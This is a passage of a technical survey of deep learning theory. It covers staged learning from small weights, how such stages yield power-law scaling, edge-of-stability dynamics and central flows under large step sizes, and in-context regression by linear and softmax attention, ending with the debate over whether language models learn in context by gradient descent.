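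Kunin and colleagues proved that the procedure matches gradient flow as α tends to zero only for diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input coordinate by a product of two weights. Their proof shows that it visits the same saddles at the same times as an algorithm that Pesme and Flammarion had already derived from gradient flow. For fully connected linear networks the match is a conjecture with support from simulations, and there is no general proof. (The two ReLU neurons of an earlier section leave their saddle in another way, by separating after both have grown.)

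The procedure also gives a new account of how networks learn modular addition, a standard task in research on what trained networks represent. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Each number is encoded as a cyclic shift of a fixed vector. For a network with quadratic activations, Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant neuron's utility is largest when its weights form cosine waves at the strongest frequency in that vector, and that there are no other local maxima. Once a group of neurons has fitted this frequency, the utility keeps the same form but without that frequency. The network should therefore learn the frequencies from strongest to weakest.

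This argument assumes that a whole group of neurons activates together. With the usual encoding, a single 1 among zeros, all frequencies are equally strong, so their strengths do not determine the order in which they are learned. Training also uses all p² pairs, so the argument does not explain why networks generalise to unseen pairs.

Two papers study networks with more than one hidden layer. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) analyses gradient flow in homogeneous networks, including deep ones, near saddles where some of the weights are zero. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) train one layer at a time from vanishing weights. Each layer then mainly amplifies the leading eigenvectors of the average of yzzᵀ, where z is the output of the layer below. A feature of high degree in the input can have low degree in z, which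 makes it easier to find. Dandi and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about deep networks in general. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, picking these eigenvectors directly gave a lower error than layer-by-layer gradient descent when data and training time were limited.

### Larger initial weights and competition

When the initial weights are small, each neuron responds almost only to the target. At the usual scale, neurons influence each other through the network's output from the first step. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* that learning still proceeds in stages at this scale. Their target is a sum of r neurons with perpendicular weight vectors and an even activation such as |z|. The times below omit logarithmic factors.

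1. After a time of about 1/r, the neurons have grown until the network's average output is right.
2. After a time of about 1, the weights have moved into the space spanned by the target's directions.
3. After a time of about r, some neurons have aligned with the individual directions and replaced the rest.

When the label is the sum of |z| over 20 directions, the mean accounts for 97% of the average squared label and the degree-2 part for 2.4%. The degree-2 part is a sum of squares like the one at the start of this section, so it depends only on the space the directions span. Only the remaining 0.3% can be used to tell the individual directions apart.

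After the first stage, the total squared length of the neurons hardly changes, so one group can grow only if another shrinks. Zhou and colleagues describe this with two quantities. The favoured one, p, has a target value of 1, and its competitor q has no part in the target. Their ratio obeys

d log(q/p)/dt = −κ(1 − p)

for a positive constant κ. As p approaches 1 its advantage disappears, and q shrinks only like 1/t, as the neurons of the wrong sign do in the one-input example of the mean-field section. Weight decay keeps p slightly below 1, which makes q/p shrink exponentially.

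The theorem requires r to be roughly between log²d and log³d, the width to be at least d³, and the number of examples to be slightly more than d³. It also modifies gradient flow briefly, for technical reasons. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 20 directions, ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages with 250 neurons and 50,000 examples, both far below d³, which is a million in this case.

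### How steps add up to a power law

As language models and their training sets grow, the loss tends to fall smoothly, roughly as a power of their size. Learning in steps can produce such a curve if there are many steps of unequal size. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of functions, each depending on one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the function for direction j has the coefficient aⱼ = j^(−β), with β > ½.

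- Until training finds direction j, it contributes about aⱼ² = j^(−2β) to the loss.
- The gradient signal for direction j is proportional to aⱼ, so finding it takes a time of about 1/aⱼ = j^β.
- By time t, training has found about J = t^(1/β) directions. The loss is the sum of j^(−2β) over all j above J, which is proportional to J^(1−2β).

Together, these give

loss ∝ t^(−(2β−1)/β).

With β = 1, about 5.8% of the loss remains after ten directions and 0.6% after a hundred. A student with m neurons can find only about m directions, so its loss levels off near m^(−(2β−1)).

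In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved both exponents, up to logarithms, for even activations with information exponent above 2. They train both layers at once with online SGD, starting from small weights. Once a neuron has fitted one direction, that direction drops out of the error, and the network continues learning the others almost independently. The squared overlap with each direction stays below 1/√d until shortly before the network learns it, so each transition is sharp.

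Quadratic activations have information exponent 2, and the directions interact more strongly. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues obtained the same exponents for this case in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025). The loss depends on the student's weights only through one matrix, which follows a version of the equation du/dt = 2u(s − u) from the linear network. The proof bounds the matrix's path between solutions in which the directions do not interact. If β is below ½, the many weak directions account for most of the variance, and the loss stays high until training has found a fixed fraction of all the directions.

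The exponent for the number of examples is different. With noisy labels, a method can detect a coefficient from n examples only if it is larger than about √(d/n), so finding direction j takes about d/aⱼ² = j^(2β)d examples. Adding up the undiscovered directions as before gives the exponent in the table. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, proved this cascade for even functions with a nonzero degree-2 Hermite coefficient. They also derived the best error rates any method can achieve, and showed that taking the leading eigenvectors of a suitable matrix achieves them. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) had derived such rates for quadratic and diagonal networks.

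| Resource | When direction j appears | How the loss falls | With β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time t, fixed step size | j^β | t^(−(2β−1)/β) | 1/t |
| Student width m | m ≈ j | m^(−(2β−1)) | 1/m |
| Noisy examples n | n ≈ j^(2β)d | (n/d)^(−(2β−1)/(2β)) | √(d/n) |

The first row does not count examples, because online SGD also needs smaller steps to find weaker directions. In Ren and colleagues' theorem, the number of examples also includes the factor 1/aⱼ² for the weakest direction learned. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) adds up steps in the same way for another solvable model, in the limit of infinite width and vanishing initial weights.

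So far, the resemblance to language models is only in shape. In a simulation with 3,200 inputs and 2,400 directions, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues obtained a power law that looks like those measured in language models, but they did not compare exponents. Matching a single exponent would mean little, because β is free and can produce any time exponent between 0 and 2. A power law also doesn't show that a network learns features, since linear models with fixed random features produce power laws too. The theorems also assume Gaussian inputs and perpendicular directions, and nobody has shown that text breaks down into separate skills whose strengths follow a power law.

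Measuring the exponents for both training time and width would be a stricter test. If the loss falls with training time like t^(−a), then with the same β it must fall with width like m^(−a/(2−a)), so an exponent of 0.5 in time implies one of about 0.33 in width. To apply this test to a language model, one would first have to know how the number of skills it can hold grows with its number of parameters.

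## Large step sizes and the edge of stability

Most of the convergence proofs so far concern gradient flow or steps so small that each one lowers the loss. Practitioners usually take larger steps. The loss then goes up and down, and the step size influences which solution training reaches.

### The bound on a parabola

On the parabola ½Sx², one gradient descent step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is below 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, so x shrinks to zero. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. For example, with η = 0.5, the threshold 2/η is 4. At S = 4.2 the factor is −1.1, and x grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

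With several weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, has to stay below 2/η. The smoothness argument from the first section gives the same bound, because its guarantee that a step lowers the loss requires the smoothness constant β to be below 2/η.

### Training at the bound

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during full-batch training, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. In one run, they trained a fully connected tanh network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of η = 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a parabola, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

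But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over long periods, though not at every step. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and the rise in sharpness before it progressive sharpening. They found both in convolutional networks, a transformer trained on text and deep linear networks. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new bound of 300.

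Staying below the bound can be very slow. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness along gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping gradient descent stable throughout would require a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

Sharpening is weaker in very wide networks with the lazy scaling. With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training. There is no general explanation of why the sharpness rises.

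### The step size as a selector of minima

The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² has sharpness a² + b² at its minima. With a step size of 0.5, only minima with a² + b² below 4 are stable, so |a| must lie between about 0.52 and 1.93. All the minima have zero loss, but gradient descent can settle only at the stable ones. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) notes that no minimum is stable for step sizes above 1, because even the flattest minima have a sharpness of 2.

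Gradient flow started at (2, 0) ends near (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is 4.47. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 cannot stay there. From the same start, the network's output goes from 0 to 2, back to 0, then to 1.13 and 0.95, and the weights converge to about (1.46, 0.68), where the sharpness is 2.61. If gradient descent starts next to the flow's end point, with an output of 1.01, the error alternates in sign and grows to 0.40 within 21 steps. Meanwhile, the imbalance a² − b² shrinks, which lowers the sharpness, and the run ends near (1.79, 0.56) with a sharpness of 3.5.

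*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) derives the exact limit on the step size for losses of this type. For the two-weight loss and step sizes below 1, gradient descent converges to a minimum from almost every start with

η(a² + b²) − η²(ab − 1) < 4,

and from almost no start where the left-hand side is larger than 4. With η = 0.5, a start next to a minimum whose sharpness is between 4 and 8 therefore leads to a different, flatter minimum. Next to a minimum with sharpness above 8, gradient descent almost never converges.

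A larger step size excludes the sharpest minima but does not reliably lead to the flattest. Both runs above ended at minima with sharpness well above 2. Close to the limit, arbitrarily close starting points can lead to very different minima. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes a proof that these dynamics are chaotic.

### Why training does not diverge

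Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the edge of stability with a term that second-order arguments leave out. Suppose the weights are displaced from a point w by a distance x along the top eigenvector u. Then the gradient is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where S is the sharpness at w and ∇S its gradient. The second term makes the weights oscillate. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss and does not depend on the sign of x, so on both sides of the valley it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

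Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In the simplest version of the analysis, one step changes x and y as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². While the oscillation x is small, the sharpness rises. Once the sharpness passes the bound, the oscillation grows. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and once it is below the bound, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. Damian, Nichani and Lee compare this to predator-prey cycles.

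There is a proof that gradient descent stays close to a constrained run, which returns after every step to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η. The difference between the two runs follows equations like those above. The proof assumes progressive sharpening, a single eigenvalue at the bound and limits on the higher derivatives. It covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, about one cycle, and does not establish convergence.

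In experiments, the equations stayed accurate for much longer. They closely predicted the measured loss and sharpness for two small networks on CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer transformer on a text task, and gradient descent stayed near the constrained run throughout training. Some runs, especially with the logistic loss, needed a more general version of the equations because the fourth derivatives were too large.

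### Averaging the oscillation out

When several eigenvalues reach the bound, their oscillations interact and often become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore model only the average path. With one eigenvalue at the bound, replacing x² by its average σ² gives

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

The sharpness stays exactly at 2/η only if σ² = 2α/β, and the central flow is the equation with this value. It equals gradient flow with the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness removed. When several eigenvalues are at 2/η, a covariance matrix replaces σ². When the sharpness is below 2/η, there is no oscillation and the central flow is gradient flow.

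A simple example is the loss ½yx² − εy, where ε is small. The weight y is also the sharpness of the valley along x = 0, and gradient descent slowly increases y. The central flow predicts that y stops rising at 2/η, where η is the step size, and that x² then averages 2ε. For ε = 0.01, the typical size of x is about 0.14.

The prediction can fail for this loss because x shrinks almost to zero while y is below the bound, and the oscillation then takes so long to grow back that y rises far past 2/η. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, adds a small slope in x to prevent this.

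Cohen, Damian and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along the central flow. They derived the flow heuristically, assuming that the oscillation is fast and that third-order terms suffice, and took the cap on the sharpness from experiments. They tested the flow on six architectures, including a ResNet and a transformer, with small datasets. The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent in weight space, while gradient flow drifted away. It also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve, which lies above the flow's own loss by σ²/η when one eigenvalue is at the cap.

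The central flow matched gradient descent less closely with larger steps, ReLU activations, the cross-entropy loss and large spikes. With very large steps, gradient descent sometimes diverged midway through training although the central flow did not.

Berthier derives the central flow as a limit for losses of the form g + εh, where g forms a valley and εh adds a weak slope along it. The oscillation changes sign at every step, a self-stabilisation cycle takes about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. He calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because the method does not bound the error. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives a more detailed model that keeps the cycles and so reproduces the loss spikes.

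### What has been proved on small models

In the two-weight runs, the final sharpness was noticeably below the bound of 4, whereas in neural networks it usually ends just below 2/η. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and proves that, from a large local region of starting points, gradient descent on it converges to a point with sharpness close to the bound, as in the networks. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) gives rates for overparameterised least-squares problems and checks its assumptions for a product of any number of weights. Damian, Nichani and Lee cite a proof of global convergence for a student with one neuron.

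There is no comparable theorem for the deep networks in which Cohen, Kaur and colleagues observed the phenomenon.

### Momentum, adaptive methods and small batches

Classical momentum, which adds a fraction m of the previous step to each new one, raises the bound on the sharpness from 2/η to (2 + 2m)/η. With m = 0.9 the bound is 3.8/η, and the sharpness in full-batch training rises to that value.

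RMSProp divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Stability then depends on the sharpness of the Hessian rescaled by these step sizes, which hovers around 2. Oscillations restore stability both by lowering the curvature and by enlarging the gradients, which makes the steps smaller. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the curvature reduction from the central flow, training moved into sharper regions and became slower.

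Their central flows did not cover momentum. Regis and Chewi (2026) derived versions for momentum and Adam in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. These flows followed the training runs before and after the runs reached the edge of stability. The results still apply only to full-batch training.

Small batches can make training unstable even when the average curvature is below the bound. Suppose that three sevenths of the examples have the loss 3.5x² and the rest have no gradient. The average curvature is 3, so full-batch training with η = 0.5 multiplies x by −0.5. With random batches of m examples, each step multiplies the average of x² by

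0.25 + 3/m,

so it grows if m is below 4. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes the corresponding stochastic edge of stability, where reducing the batch size can make training diverge on the local quadratic approximation. The ordinary sharpness does not have to settle at any fixed value in this regime, although large steps and small batches tend to keep it lower.

### Linear self-attention

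Balasubramanian (2026), in *Unbiased Gradients, Moving Stability Boundaries*, studied mini-batch training of a linear attention layer that learns regression from examples in its prompt. If the prompts share certain directions, training from suitable initializations reduces exactly to the two-weight problem, with a different curvature and label for each prompt. The reduction is approximate for long, independent prompts.

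Full-batch training never leaves the region given by the inequality for the two-weight loss. A mini-batch update equals the full-batch update on average, but its random errors increase the average of the squared weights, which appear in the inequality. At the boundary, the noise therefore pushes the weights outwards on average. For a given step size and position, the probability of crossing the boundary in one step falls at least exponentially with the batch size.

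In an example with two kinds of prompts and a = b at the start, nearly all runs with batches of one escaped within 500 steps, as did 96% with batches of two and 7% with batches of four. Balasubramanian proved that almost every run in this example eventually escapes at any finite batch size. The example uses a fixed step size and prompts with very different curvatures, so the result does not imply that all mini-batch training diverges. In four small softmax transformers trained on text, smaller batches in the first step led to larger average changes in curvature, as the theory predicts.

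### Which guarantees survive

| Result | With a fixed step size at the edge of stability |
|---|---|
| Every step lowers the loss | fails, because the sharpness is not below 2/η |
| Wang's and Mu and Klabjan's convergence to a small gradient | does not apply, because the step size has to be small enough for the loss to fall |
| Exponential decay in the lazy regime | survives in its own setting, where the steps are small and the kernel hardly changes |
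| The solution that gradient flow reaches | can differ from the one gradient descent reaches |
| Avoidance of strict saddles | survives for almost all step sizes in the networks Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar cover, if training converges and the other conditions hold |
| Ibragimov and Jentzen's convergence of bounded runs | does not apply, because the step size has to shrink over time |
| Do and colleagues' inactive neurons | survives, because an inactive neuron has zero gradient at any step size |

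Adapting the step size to the sharpness could keep the classical guarantees. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tried a step size of 1 divided by the current sharpness, but training was much slower than with a constant step size of 1 divided by the initial sharpness. Mu and Klabjan used a rule based on the size of the weights and the loss, which trained faster and more stably on CIFAR-10 than constant step sizes. Whether keeping the loss falling at every step slows training therefore depends on the rule.

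## Attention that learns regression from examples in the prompt

Language models can solve a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. The best-understood case of this in-context learning is linear regression with a single layer of linear attention. Gradient flow provably finds the best weights for such a layer, and a known formula describes how the trained layer uses the examples.

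### The prediction is one gradient step

Each prompt contains N examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a query x_q, whose label the model has to predict. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d coordinates and covariance matrix Λ. The labels are yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where w is a new standard Gaussian vector for every prompt. The model therefore has to infer w from the examples instead of memorising it.

Each example becomes a token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query becomes the token (x_q, 0). Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights. Suppose the layer computes its scores from the inputs alone and copies only the labels. Its prediction is then

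ŷ = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ·Ax_q) vyᵢ,

where the matrix A is the product of the key and query matrices and the number v is the value weight. The query token contributes nothing because its label entry is zero. With P = vAᵀ and β = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, this becomes

ŷ = (Pβ)·x_q.

Ordinary regression finds the vector u that minimises (1/2N) Σᵢ (u·xᵢ − yᵢ)². At u = 0 the gradient is −β, so u = Pβ is the result of one gradient step from zero, with the matrix P in place of the step size. Such a matrix, called a preconditioner, allows longer steps in some directions than in others. This holds for any A and v, even if the resulting P makes the fit worse, so the quality of the fit depends on which P training finds.

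*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) gives a formula for weights that minimize the training loss of a single linear attention layer. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that if the inputs vary equally in all directions, all weights that minimize this loss make the layer perform one step of ordinary gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

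### Why gradient flow reaches the best step

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training gets there. They study gradient flow on the population loss. The value weight v starts at a small positive number s, and A starts as s times a random positive semidefinite matrix of norm 1. All other entries that could affect the prediction start at zero and stay there. If s²‖Γ‖√d is below 2, the flow converges to a global minimum with P = Γ⁻¹, where

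Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N)I

and tr Λ is the sum of the variances of the input coordinates.

The loss is not convex because v and A multiply each other, as the weights do in the two-weight example. But for a fixed v, the loss is a convex quadratic function of A. The gradient with respect to A alone gives a PL inequality whose constant is proportional to v², so the proof has to show that v stays away from zero.

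The condition on s makes the initial loss lower than the loss at v = 0, and gradient flow never raises the loss, so v cannot reach zero. It also cannot come arbitrarily close to zero. As in the two-weight example, the imbalance v² − ‖A‖² keeps its initial value, here zero, so a tiny v would mean a tiny A and a loss close to its value at the origin. The PL inequality therefore holds along the whole path, and the loss decays exponentially. For small s, the guaranteed rate is proportional to s², so it is slow when the initial weights are small. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave finite step sizes and other starting points to future work.

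### Ten inputs and forty examples

If the inputs have identity covariance, Γ is (1 + (d + 1)/N) times the identity. With d = 10 and N = 40 this factor is 1.275, so the trained layer multiplies β by 1/1.275, or about 0.78.

The factor is below 1 because β is a noisy estimate of w. It equals w on average, but with 40 examples its mean squared length is 1.275 times that of w. If the layer multiplies β by a factor c, its mean squared error as a share of the label variance is

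1.275c² − 2c + 1.

This is 27.5% at c = 1 and 21.6% at c = 0.78. The smaller factor makes the estimate of w slightly too small, but it reduces the error from noise by more than the underestimate adds.

Least squares would make no error here, since 40 noiseless examples are more than enough to determine 10 unknowns. The layer would have to invert each prompt's input covariance to do the same, but it uses the same P for every prompt.

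The test prompts can be longer than the training prompts. The formulas of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett then give these errors for d = 10:

| Examples per training prompt | Examples per test prompt | Error as a share of label variance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 21.6% |
| 40 | 400 | 6.3% |
| 40 | unlimited | 4.7% |
| 400 | 400 | 2.7% |
| 400 | unlimited | 0.07% |

In general the error is of order 1/M + 1/N² for test prompts with M examples. Longer test prompts cannot remove the second term, because the layer still shrinks its estimate by the amount suited to N examples.

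P also corrects for differences in variance between the input coordinates. On a long prompt, β is close to Λw, so an ordinary gradient step would overweight the directions in which the inputs vary most. The trained P cancels this distortion because it is close to Λ⁻¹, the inverse of the input covariance in the training prompts.

### When the inputs change

This stored covariance becomes a problem if the test inputs follow a different distribution. Suppose every input in a long test prompt is twice as large as in training. The labels double too, so β is four times as large, but P stays the same and the prediction is four times too large. The mean squared error is then nine times the variance of the labels. Always predicting zero would give an error equal to that variance, and least squares would give no error.

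Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that, if the prompts are long enough, the layer also tolerates noisy labels, a w of any length, and a query from a different distribution than the examples. If the labels are not a linear function of the inputs, the layer comes close to the best linear predictor.

Training on varied inputs does not fix the problem. In another of their theorems, every prompt has its own random variances, and gradient flow again reaches a global minimum. If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the prediction on long prompts is on average a third of the correct value. Their formula implies a mean squared error of a third of the label variance, even with unlimited examples. This error comes from the architecture rather than the training, because no single P suits all the prompts.

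Larger models do better, as Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found when they trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on regression with 20 inputs. The models trained on only one covariance did well on random covariances of moderate size but failed when the variances were 4 or 9 times larger. Training on random covariances helped, though these models still did not match least squares at the largest scale. The error also jumped when test prompts were longer than the training prompts. The researchers suspect this happened because the position encodings were never trained beyond that length.

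### One drop or several

Merging the key and query matrices into A changes how the weights evolve during training, but not their final values. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the merged and separate versions, using several attention heads and small initial weights.

With merged matrices, the prediction is linear in the products of the entries of β and x_q. The layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with these products as inputs and a single output. The only stationary points of gradient flow are then the point where all weights are zero and the global minima. The loss stays on one plateau and then drops once. For inputs with identity covariance and tiny initial weights, Zhang, Singh and colleagues solved the training equations exactly. The factor in front of β rises along an S-shaped curve to the value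 computed above, 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N).

With separate key and query matrices of rank one, each head computes its part of the prediction from a value weight v, a key vector k and a query vector q. Gradient flow can now stop at 2^d different functions, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of Λ. Starting from small weights, it visits only d + 1 of them, because it learns the eigenvectors one at a time, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, moving from saddle to saddle as in linear networks.

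In one experiment, Λ had the eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the prompts had 31 examples. The theory gives the following values:

| Eigenvectors learned | Loss | Relative time needed to learn the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 16 |

The loss levels matched the plateaus in six simulated runs. The wait at each plateau is proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. When the initial weights are small, these waits are much longer than with merged matrices, because each head multiplies three trained factors instead of two. This is the cubic case in Kunin and colleagues' analysis of dormant neurons.

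If training stops on a plateau after m drops in the loss, the layer performs principal component regression. It projects the query onto the m directions in which the inputs vary most and predicts from those. Training has fewer clear plateaus when the heads have higher rank. With eight input directions, there were eight plateaus at rank one, four at rank two and two at rank four. All the key and query vectors in a head share one value weight, and once it has grown, the head's remaining vectors learn quickly.

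Zhang, Singh and colleagues proved where the stationary points are. They derived the order in which training visits these points by guessing the form of the weights during training, and simulations support the guess. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus, and the largest made the loss decay smoothly and exponentially, as in the lazy regime. In experiments that added the softmax back, the loss still dropped once with merged matrices and several times with separate ones.

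The stages also depend on the optimiser. The optimiser Muon makes all the singular values of each weight update roughly equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version of Muon on the same kind of layer and finds that all the heads learn at the same time.

### Softmax attention that is almost linear

Softmax attention becomes linear in the query when the prompt is long and the tokens are Gaussian. Suppose the tokens x′ have mean zero and covariance Σ, and the softmax weights each token in proportion to exp(a·x′), where the vector a depends linearly on the query. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(a·x′) and normalizing shifts its mean from 0 to Σa without changing its covariance. As the number of tokens grows, their weighted average therefore approaches Σa, which is linear in the query.

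Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, used this to prove convergence for softmax attention with any number of layers, all trained together on a finite sample. Their task is not in-context learning, since a single linear map Φ generates all the labels and the weights can simply store it. (They cite Boursier and Boyer for results on in-context regression with one softmax layer.)

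In the limit of infinite data, a single layer has to make the product of two matrices equal a target, which is a larger version of the two-weight problem. The token covariance distorts this product. Goel and colleagues therefore rewrite the weights of each layer in coordinates that cancel the covariance of its incoming tokens, and run gradient descent there. In the original coordinates this is preconditioned gradient descent. The method is called Hera, and the theorem covers a restricted variant, Hera-PSD. With high probability, after t steps on n examples, the population loss exceeds its minimum by at most about

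e^(−ct) + d⁴(log n)/n,

up to constant factors.

The bound does not get worse with depth, but a penalty keeps the total contribution of the earlier layers small and leaves the last layer to fit the rest. The theorem also restricts the target. If the inputs have identity covariance, Φ must be symmetric with all eigenvalues above 1.

Goel and colleagues also trained three-layer models to predict the next state of a small chaotic system. The test error was lowest with Hera, the version without a guarantee, at 0.04. It was 0.27 with Hera-PSD, 1.83 with Muon and 2.22 with AdamW.

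*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves that gradient flow converges when training a single multi-head softmax attention layer on in-context regression. The proof reduces training to equations for the eigenvalues of the weight matrices. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that trained layers of this kind come within a constant factor of the best possible error.

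### Learning a different algorithm from the teacher's

In classification, the softmax does something that linear attention cannot. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider prompts with labels yᵢ = ±1, where the sign of θ*·xᵢ determines the label. With zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, the loss of a candidate direction θ on the prompt is

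L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ).

The exponential loss L is the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ) over N tokens, so its negative gradient is the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ)zᵢ. A softmax layer whose score for token i is −θ·zᵢ computes the sum of exp(−θ·zᵢ)zᵢ divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is NL. Its output is therefore exactly −∇L/L. Adding a positive multiple of this output to θ is one step of normalised gradient descent, whose steps do not shrink as the loss approaches zero.

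Zhang and Cao then trained such a layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent with step size α. The layer's weights start at zero, and training by gradient descent changes only two numbers, the size of the output and the scale of the scores. If N is at least of order d² and the learning rate is small enough, both numbers converge exponentially to a unique minimum. The proof again uses a PL inequality. For inputs of variance 1, the output size ends near 1.65α and the score scale near 1, so the layer performs normalised gradient descent.

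Zhang and Cao suggest that transformers may learn algorithms that differ from their teacher's. But a softmax always normalises, so this layer could hardly have learned a method without normalisation. The two methods also nearly agree on the training prompts. The starting direction θ₀ is random and has length 1, so in high dimensions θ₀·zᵢ is close to a standard Gaussian and L(θ₀) is close to e^(1/2), or 1.65. Dividing by the loss then has the same effect as changing the step size.

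The difference shows when the trained layer runs repeatedly, each time starting from its previous output. After R rounds the direction of θ differs from θ* by at most order

(log N)/(αR) + d/N,

ignoring logarithms in the second term. This holds for new prompts whose inputs follow any centred log-concave distribution, a family that includes Gaussians with any covariance. The regression layer fails on such changes because it takes a single step with a stored preconditioner. The repeated layer keeps going until it approaches the direction that separates the prompt's own examples with the widest margin.

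*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studies a task with several classes and input vectors of length 1. It shows that linear attention can take an ordinary gradient step on the classification loss. It also shows that a softmax layer can take the step in the feature space of a kernel that gives nearby examples more weight, with a smaller step size when many examples lie close to the query. Trained one-layer models behaved much like these constructions, and softmax attention did better than linear attention on the harder versions of the task.

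The only result so far for reinforcement learning is local. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, trained linear attention to imitate the updates of two standard algorithms and proved that training converges exponentially if it starts close enough to the right weights.

### Do language models learn by gradient descent?

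In all these theorems, the model trains on prompts built for one kind of task. Language models train on text, and researchers disagree about whether they also learn from their prompts by gradient descent.

One argument in favour applies to any transformer block. Let W be the weight matrix that receives the attention layer's output. Suppose this output is the vector a without the examples in the prompt and a′ with them. Then

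Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖².

The examples therefore have the same effect as a change ΔW in the weights. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that in a simplified linear setting this change is exactly one gradient step on the squared errors of the examples. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends this equivalence to the blocks of the Llama and Gemma language models, and shows that the updates can be written as gradient steps on a suitably constructed loss.

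This is weak evidence of learning, because the identity holds for any vectors a and a′ as long as a is not zero, even if the prompt is nonsense. ΔW also differs from token to token, so the model never arrives at a single set of updated weights to use for every query. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* acknowledges this limit. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity further but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

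The main critics are Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They object that the supporting experiments used models trained specifically for in-context learning, and that the hand-built weights in the constructions do not resemble those of real language models. They also tested LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Putting examples in its prompt changed its output probabilities differently from training it on examples by gradient descent, and how the two compared varied with the dataset and the number of examples. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

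Their comparison tests whether prompting resembles gradient descent on the model's own weights. The regression theorems instead describe a gradient step on a small linear model that exists only inside the layer's computation. A language model could take such a step even if prompting it does not resemble gradient descent on its own weights, so the LLaMA-7B results do not rule this out.

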